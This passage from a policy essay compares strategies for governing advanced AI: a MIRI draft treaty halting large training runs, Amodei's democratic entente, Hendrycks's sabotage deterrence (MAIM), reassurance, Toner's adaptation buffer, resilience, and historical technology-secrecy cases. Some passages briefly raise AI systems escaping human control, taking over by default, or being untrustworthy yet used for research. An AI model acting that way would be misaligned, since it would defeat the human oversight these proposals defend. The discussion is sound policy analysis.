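The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would run inspections, keep the registers and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

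### Limits on training

The draft's two main compute thresholds are 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would ban training runs above the higher threshold and monitor those between the two. Anyone planning a monitored run would have to submit all the code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval before training began. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, even for runs above the higher threshold.

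The ban line of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the line below what developers already use because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous and because they wanted to leave a margin for algorithmic progress.

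By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Members couldn't stop people from running these models, so the draft leaves that legal. It limits further training of them through a separate ban on training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

### Registering and consolidating chips

To enforce these limits, members would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster that exceeded 16 H100s in computing capacity or in memory (1,280 gigabytes) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Chips would count as one cluster if they shared a site, had fast connections between them or worked together on a job. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

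The cluster limit supports the training limits, because a cluster of 16 H100s would take years to reach the ban line. Such a cluster can perform at most 15,824 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI calculations. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so it would need about five years. Scher and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that the owner uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and keeps them 50 per cent utilised. The same cluster would then take two years.

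| Limit | What happens above it | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, for models that predate the agreement | Ban on further training | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training | 5 years | 2 years |

Training a large model from scratch on an unregistered cluster of this size would therefore be slow. Improving downloaded weights in breach of the rule on existing models would be much faster, so the cluster limit offers less protection against it. The paper suggests that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents, which would double all these times but leave inspectors with many more clusters to find.

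Each member would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay in place under monitoring. Owners would keep their hardware, though those with small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

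Under the paper's more detailed timetable, inspectors would start with the largest clusters, reaching those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would spend up to two years tracking down the rest. On the paper's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 900 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 13 days, long before the day-100 deadline for clusters of its size. One such run would make little difference when dozens of models trained with that much compute already exist, but a cluster that stayed hidden for years would be a greater concern.

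### Tracking new chips and how people use them

Finding old chips would achieve little if new ones kept disappearing, so inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitoring would be easier because production is concentrated in a few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Most AI chips probably come from only two or three TSMC plants. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's own chip industry is an exception, and it would need monitoring too.

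The Council could also cap yearly production, so that no member could build up a stockpile and then leave. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, could not easily join as a state. The paper suggests copying the island's arrangement for nuclear inspections, which it accepts without belonging to the non-proliferation treaty.

Chips in declared facilities could keep running existing models. To check for forbidden training, inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun work that the operator had declared. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder large training runs because these move far more data between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, it would have to switch its chips off. Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive checks but no exemption, whereas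 the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses. It is harder to say whether such checks would catch a determined cheat in time.

### Restrictions on research

To slow algorithmic progress, the agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips or ways of making them. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

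Each member would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. In a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency would interview former AI researchers, and governments would track their whereabouts. In the paper, Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials do the interviews and that the tracking be limited to people's employment. They think this is manageable because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress.

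The research ban is one of the weakest parts of the plan, as its lead author admits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called the methods for checking the ban a "kitchen sink approach" and said he was not sure they would work. The ban also has a legal problem, because although American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

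### Penalties for members and non-members

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then take the matter to the Council. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They are meant as a last resort and may not be used as an excuse to annex territory or change a government.

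Members would normally refuse to sell non-member states AI chips or the machines for making them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states, though members might end that too. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, it would face the same escalation from sanctions to force. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Others could still attack it if it later started a dangerous project.

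The rules are much stronger against small states than against the United States and China, which lead the coalition. The Council needs consensus to order an inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by letting any member take protective action without the Council's prior approval. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival has bombed one of its data centres.

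### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues accept that a long halt would give up the benefits of more advanced AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They argue that people could keep using current models and developing specialised ones, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would outweigh these losses. Some people think stopping AI would itself be dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, puts the risk of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. But if people never develop AI, he puts the chance of death or severe decline within a century at more than 50 per cent. AI Impacts replies that bioweapons, stagnation and authoritarianism are real problems but much less likely than that to ruin civilisation, and that progress in other industries would continue.

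The loss would be smaller if the halt were short, and some AI companies hope that early AGIs could quickly work out how to make superintelligence safe. The MIRI team thinks this might succeed but calls relying on it an irresponsible gamble. The early systems would have to be capable enough to solve the problem, and their developers would need good reason to trust them or a way to get useful work from them without that trust.

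The agreement could also concentrate power. It would give governments registers of computing hardware and records of researchers' jobs, and the United States and China could amend the text without other members' consent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but consider the present course worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

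Other critics, including the researchers Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, think a permanent ban would eventually need a global police state like Suleyman's dystopia or Bostrom's panopticon. AI Impacts replies that the restraints it studied worked through ordinary institutions, and that a police state would be no more likely than a normal law to last a thousand years, since both would need each new generation to believe in them. That weakens the case for a police state, but it does not show that ordinary laws would be enough if people could one day build AGI on a home computer.

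The most immediate obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and both governments' reactions to the call for slower development in September 2026 suggest that this had not changed. The AI industry is also much larger than the industries that earlier treaties restricted. Scher and colleagues note that the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. After a rough adjustment for the difference between share value and annual sales, they still find AI to be about 30 times larger.

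The team replies that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. Grace makes the same argument about the arms race, but both versions persuade only leaders who already believe the risk is high. In the meantime, the team proposes starting gradually with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

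Scher and colleagues warn that a gradual start also has risks, because every year of delay lets more chips spread and gives governments more time to build secret data centres. Delay also brings AI systems closer to doing much of the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones, which Scher and colleagues think would be much harder. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter. Leicht and Singer's 2026 account suggests that this is changing.

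## The argument for staying ahead, deterring rivals and preparing for spread

MIRI's agreement would work only if the United States and China both wanted a halt. Many people who worry about AGI doubt that they will, so they plan for some projects to escape the rules. Some want democracies to build AGI first. Others expect rival states to sabotage each other's projects, and still others would rather prepare society for dangerous capabilities that they think will spread anyway. Much of their disagreement is about how much harm a single project could do.

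### Staying ahead

The best-known case for staying ahead in AI comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that backed its strategy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would eventually be better off accepting the deal than competing.

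Amodei's main fear is AI in the hands of a dictatorship. Dictators today depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could remove that limit. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that nuclear weapons might not protect other countries, because powerful AI might locate missile submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Since each generation of AI helps build the next, whoever leads could also pull further ahead. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* makes a similar case for having democracies lead frontier AI development.

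In the 2026 essay, Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, he says, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop. But he thinks denying them chips could hold them back for a few years, and democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully.

The size of the lead determines how much extra care the coalition could take. Amodei puts China several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, but the gap between finished models is smaller. If it is six months, as the MIRI team estimated, the coalition could spend at most six months on extra safety work before rivals caught up, and less if it had overestimated its lead. Amodei's plan therefore needs chip restrictions to widen the gap.

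The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead, but it has often treated regulation as a threat to the American lead. It saw Anthropic as hindering that lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused the company of using fear to win rules that suited it. The administration assumes that safety rules would slow the leader down, and that losing the race is more dangerous than winning it carelessly.

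Both positions have since shifted. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the administration now practises a kind of informal licensing, and by July 2026 its concerns had forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside testing be compulsory for the largest models and that the government have the power to block unsafe releases, as in aviation safety. This went well beyond the transparency laws that Anthropic had supported in 2025, and by the autumn Amodei was among the executives asking for a slower pace.

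The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the entente would defeat its own purpose. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and both sides lose if either one builds it. He wants each country to set safety standards out of self-interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could build "tool AI" that people can control, but they could not build AGI until they showed quantitatively that it was safe.

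Amodei expects China to race whatever the democracies do, so in his view holding back would gain nothing. He thinks the risk of losing control is real but manageable, while Tegmark thinks AI would take over by default. If Tegmark is right about control, it hardly matters who wins the race. As Tegmark hints, Amodei has a commercial interest in a strategy that depends on scaling quickly, although Amodei lists AI companies among the actors that might abuse the technology.

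Staying ahead protects people only if a project that finishes second can't do much damage. Amodei says defences against hostile drones or cyberattacks would require comparably powerful AI, which is a good reason to have it. But a stronger AI might not be able to stop a pathogen that was already spreading and, as Amodei acknowledges, it would not free people whose own government used AI to repress them.

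### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

A country that is losing the race could also attack the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while another built superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. The paper considers a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" that would gather chips and researchers in a desert compound. Satellites would easily spot the compound, and China would have no reason to leave it alone.

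Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's bid for dominance through AI would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or failed. If the builders lost control of the AI, everyone would be at risk, and if they kept control, they might dominate every other country. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it finished. Since each great power could do this to the others, none could expect to complete such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War, and they think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

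States could respond to a threatening project with increasingly severe measures:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants |
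| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases, and they want states to get better at them so that nobody needs missiles. They also recommend ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments should make the sequence of responses clear in advance, so that a rival doesn't mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centres far from cities. Inspections should help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, and eventually AI inspectors might check a site without revealing its secrets. States might even install jointly controlled off-switches.

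The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would let AI develop more safely. Without that threat, they think, competition could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that the first nuclear test should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million.

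### Whether the threat would work

A nuclear attack is obvious when it happens, but a superintelligence project might look like any other large data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that spies could tell the difference. They say a single undisclosed flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But they also want those companies to improve their security so that terrorists can't steal model weights, and better security would also keep out foreign spies. If rivals can't monitor a project, they may miss a real threat or attack a harmless one.

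Rivals might also have little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the developer could do two and a half years' worth of research at the old pace while a rival hesitated for three months. The recursion might run partly on chips the developer already owned, so it might not require a conspicuous new building.

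Poor visibility also weakens one of their arguments against a moratorium. They say a treaty to halt AI would be ineffective because nobody could verify it, but sabotage has a similar problem, since a state has to know what its rivals are doing to target the right project. They answer that a credible threat gives rivals a reason to open their sites to inspection. That may be true, but the same threat could back up a treaty, and MIRI's draft treaty already combines inspections with force.

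Another difficulty is the risk of escalation. Covert sabotage is the option least likely to start a war, partly because training runs often fail anyway and the victim may never be sure that anyone interfered. But a developer who blames a software bug will fix it and try again. A missile strike would leave no doubt about the threat, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. Agreeing on the steps of escalation beforehand would reduce misunderstandings, but it would not make a strike acceptable to the country it hit.

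The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* suggest that states are reluctant to openly launch preventive attacks on rivals. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. The Stuxnet computer worm attack on Iran's enrichment plant did go ahead, but it was covert and damaged the programme without ending it.

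A government could also try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be prohibitively hard. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else its owner valued. Even so, a government that believed its survival was at stake might pay for burial.

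Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, so such an agreement can hold for decades, but only while both sides want it.

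MAIM works best against a huge, visible project run by a state with a lot to lose. It assumes that one such project could threaten every other country, since otherwise the risk of war would be hard to justify. It also assumes that rivals would have time to intervene before the damage occurs.

### Keeping AI from rogue actors

Threats of sabotage would do little to deter terrorists, who are less predictable and may have no data centres to attack. For these groups and for small pariah states, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes separate controls modelled on those for nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer. Trusted companies might be exempt, but they would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that chips were in their recorded locations, and owners would have to prove that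 they had destroyed old ones. Chips might also confirm their own location and lock if someone tampered with them.

The plan would also tighten security for model weights and add safeguards to stop models from helping with attacks. Its chip register resembles MIRI's but has a narrower purpose. States could keep training powerful models of their own, so they might find it easier to cooperate on this than on a halt. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts explore whether their governments could work together against misuse of AI by such actors.

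Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies spread freely when they mainly help defenders. They would restrict those that give attackers a large advantage and could cause a catastrophe, such as AI that can design pathogens or attack power grids. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, despite its limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with capable AI could do far worse.

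### Reassuring rivals

If a country might attack because it fears being dominated, one way to prevent the attack is to reduce the fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone such overwhelming power, but a rival might still attack if it believed AI would.

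They note that scholars disagree widely about how likely such a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely. Even if the American government kept its distance from AI companies, a rival might not believe it. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American state power, although it was built by a company based in Britain and owned by Google's parent.

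Promises alone would be hard to trust. Breaking a public promise would normally damage a country's reputation, but the damage might seem trivial to a country that could dominate the world. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government with good intentions today may be replaced, or may change its mind once it has enough power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

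More convincing commitments would make trampling difficult or impossible. One option is hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, but some of the strongest options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest accept that even these commitments might not reassure a rival that was certain the United States both would gain overwhelming power and wanted to abuse it.

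Real governments will probably be less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a country overwhelming power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse that power. The chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. If American restraint cut the chance of abuse to 20 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 5 per cent, which might no longer seem worth a war. The reassurance might not have to last forever, since the rival could expect to catch up.

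Restraint would be hard to combine with Amodei's entente, which openly aims at military superiority. Restraint would also address only part of the fear behind MAIM. A promise not to abuse superintelligence would not reassure a government that expects its builders to lose control of it, so the United States would also have to show that it could build the system safely.

### Preparing for dangerous capabilities to spread

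Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI may help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner argues that trying indefinitely to stop such capabilities from spreading would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

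Controls on the most advanced AI can therefore work even when controls on a particular dangerous ability cannot. Toner thinks export controls could limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. In her analogy, if a bomb needed less uranium every year, inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

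Toner proposes treating the period after a capability appears in the leading models, but before it spreads widely, as an "adaptation buffer". In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could fix weak software in power and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop treatments that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch rather than expert recommendations.

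Governments and companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or predicting the danger earlier. If testers predicted a capability a year before it first appeared, and open-weight developers matched it two years after, defenders would have three years to prepare. Toner therefore supports modest delays in releasing new capabilities. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together.

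Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how a buffer can work in practice. It gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for defensive work. Axios reported that the European Union was still negotiating for access in July 2026, so a developer's choice of partners can decide who gets time to prepare.

### Resilience as an alternative to non-proliferation

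The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner in rejecting limits on access. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that resilience should be the main defence against catastrophic risks and warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse. They describe this as their median forecast, not a certainty. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will take decades to unfold, which would leave far more time to adapt than Amodei expects.

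Kapoor and Narayanan return to the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough that made training cheaper could destroy. A society that had relied on it would then face the danger unprepared. Resilience spreads defences across many institutions, so the failure of one matters less.

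They also think non-proliferation would become steadily more intrusive. They say publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best models, so an effective ban would have to cover open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones. Governments might end up controlling which research people could publish. New technologies would lead to demands for similar controls, and the emergency powers could become permanent.

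Cybersecurity is Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of successful adaptation. For years, free automated tools have searched software for flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a routine part of testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. For biological attacks, they point out that an attacker with the right information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get.

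If they are right that the gap is only a few months, however, it is much shorter than the couple of years Toner often sees. Hendrycks and colleagues note that infrastructure operators sometimes leave known software flaws unfixed for years, and that a destroyed power transformer can take years to replace. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that resilience requires many agencies and companies to act together, which the American government does badly. Their preferred policy could arrive too late even if it would work.

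Some harms may also be too large to absorb. A pathogen can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that resilience includes prevention, since screening DNA orders stops an attack before it starts. But if a single successful attack could kill millions, screening has to stop almost every serious attempt.

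Society can prepare for AI to spread while restricting access for a time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend adaptation alongside those controls.

The argument for preparation is most persuasive when attacks resemble ones people already know how to resist and no single attack can do irreparable damage. Toner says her argument does not cover an AI that escaped human control, because people have long dealt with criminals using new tools but have never faced machines more capable than themselves.

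## Three attempts to keep a technology secret or at home

How quickly a restricted technology leaks determines how long a country can stay ahead and how much time Toner's adaptation buffer would give defenders. Britain tried for more than a century to keep its textile machinery at home. The United States tried to keep the atomic bomb secret, and later to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. All three efforts eventually failed, but some delayed the technology's spread by years and others by only days.

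### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

David Jeremy, the main historian of the British laws, counts ten major acts between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery (*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, 1973). The acts covered metalworking, clocks, glass, pottery and mining as well as textiles.

The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, summarised the penalties. Under the 1718 Act, anyone who recruited an artisan to work abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. In 1749 Parliament raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each artisan recruited, and to £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home within six months forfeited all property in Britain, lost the right to inherit and legally became an alien. Anyone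 who exported tools for making wool or silk forfeited the tools and £200, and the customs officer who seized the tools kept half of what they sold for at auction. Further acts between 1774 and 1786 extended similar penalties to machines for cotton, iron and steel, and to their parts, models and plans, according to another extract in The Gazette.

Customs officers searching a ship could not detect what an artisan had memorized. Samuel Slater had risen from apprentice to overseer over several years in one of Derbyshire's new water-powered cotton mills. Jeremy reports that he decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a machine builder. He left England in 1789 disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System* quotes a letter Slater wrote that December to Moses Brown, a Rhode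 Island merchant, offering his experience of Richard Arkwright's works. Arkwright had patented the water frame, a powered spinning machine that even children could operate. Brown hired Slater, and a year later he had the first water-powered spinning machines in America running, the National Park Service says.

Brown's firm already owned machines based on Arkwright's designs but had failed to get them to work. Rosenbloom (2002) concludes in *Path Dependence and the Origins of Cotton Textile Manufacturing in New England* that Americans could obtain the technology only by recruiting British artisans, because nobody had written down how to build and run it. Jeremy gives a similar example from Philadelphia. A spinning mule, a later machine that made finer yarn, arrived there from England in 1783, but a mechanic tried and failed to assemble it.

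The ban on emigration was therefore more important at first than the ban on exporting machines, and it was also harder to enforce. Some emigrants lied under oath. Samuel Mearbeck, who emigrated with his cutlery tools, told customs officers in Boston that whoever imposed an oath was to blame if it was false, according to an 1817 letter quoted in *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977).

It is difficult to tell how much the laws slowed the technology's spread. Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, judges them largely ineffective, because most new British technologies found a first user overseas in less than ten years. The dates for the three main spinning machines are more mixed:

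| Machine | Introduced in Britain | First use on the Continent | First use in America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | About 1768 | 1772 | By 1775 |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1779 | 1790 |
| Mule | 1779 | 1799 | After a failed attempt in 1783 |

The laws on artisans applied only to countries outside the king's dominions, and Pennsylvania was still a British colony when the jenny reached Philadelphia in 1775. Its quick arrival is therefore weak evidence that the bans were futile, though Rosenbloom treats it as a sign that they were. The water frame, which could be brought to America only by evading the ban, took 21 years to reach a working American mill. The bans, the War of Independence and the shortage of American mechanics may each explain part of that delay.

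Knowledge alone was not enough to compete with Britain. In 1807, 17 years after Slater's success, the United States had only about 8,000 spindles, while Britain had millions. Rosenbloom attributes the gap to the cost of labour and capital in America, and says the industry grew quickly only after a trade embargo and then a war shut out British cloth.

Private secrecy may also have mattered more than the law. In *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, Jeremy finds that the spread of new cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant artisans, and he calls secretiveness within the industry the greatest barrier to that spread. Many mill owners refused to admit strangers and built high walls with gatehouses. Employers probably caused some of the delay that appears to be due to Parliament's laws.

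In 1824 a select committee reported that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined artisan from leaving. The committee also heard that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly thought they would be punished at home, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament repealed the emigration ban that year but kept controls on machinery exports, and officials licensed exceptions. In 1826 an MP complained that skilled machine-makers were emigrating every day to build abroad the machines they could not export (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*). By 1843, most of the machines on the prohibited list were leaving legally under Treasury orders, according to a speech in the Lords recorded in Hansard.

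William Gladstone, then the minister for trade, moved the final repeal that August. He told the Commons that smugglers shipped machines in pieces. Officers who seized a few parts could rarely find another buyer, so the owners bought the parts back for a nominal sum and exported them. The list was also out of date and omitted the most valuable new machines.

Gladstone estimated, according to Hansard, that the ban was adding between a quarter and a half of one per cent to foreign manufacturers' costs. By his figures, they paid about 50 per cent more for machinery than their British competitors when they had to rely on smuggling, but the difference fell to 20 or 30 per cent once Belgium had its own machine-makers. Legal imports from Britain would still cost about 10 per cent extra for carriage and 10 to 15 per cent in duty, so repeal would save foreign manufacturers only 5 to 10 per cent on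 machinery, which made up at most 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods. Gladstone wanted repeal, so he had reason to choose low figures. But his opponents still had to account for Belgium's machinery exports, which rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a year of unusual speculation. Gladstone blamed the ban for creating this competitor.

### The secrecy of the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard started trying to keep the atomic bomb secret before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), he transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. A Soviet physicist had the same idea in 1934 but did little with it, and for several years hardly anyone else thought about it.

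That changed when Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and published the result almost immediately. Within about a week of each other, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realised that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to wait and reported in *Nature* in April 1939 that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office. The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, because one team's decision to publish undid the others' restraint.

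Szilard had more success afterwards. He stopped Fermi from publishing evidence that graphite would work in a reactor, and another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. German scientists wrongly ruled graphite out and came to depend on heavy water from Norway, a supply the Allies sabotaged. Historians disagree about how much this held Germany back, because its leaders committed far fewer resources than the Americans did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign in detail and concluded that it had limited or ambiguous success at best.

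Publication did not always help rivals, either. American physicists published an article on the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but Soviet scientists missed it for three years, until spies drew their attention to plutonium. Secrecy could also reveal information. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent scientists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official history, the Smyth Report, to set limits on what scientists could discuss. It then removed one sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the omission that the problem was important.

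### Espionage and the Soviet test

Soviet intelligence had little trouble finding sources. John Cairncross, a private secretary in the British government, passed on a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, at about the time American scientists saw it. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all supplied information from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Fences and military security did not stop them because they worked inside. One Soviet estimate put the total material obtained at 10,000 typewritten pages. Money was rarely the motive. Recruiters had more success appealing to the good of the world, and the Soviet Union was then an ally.

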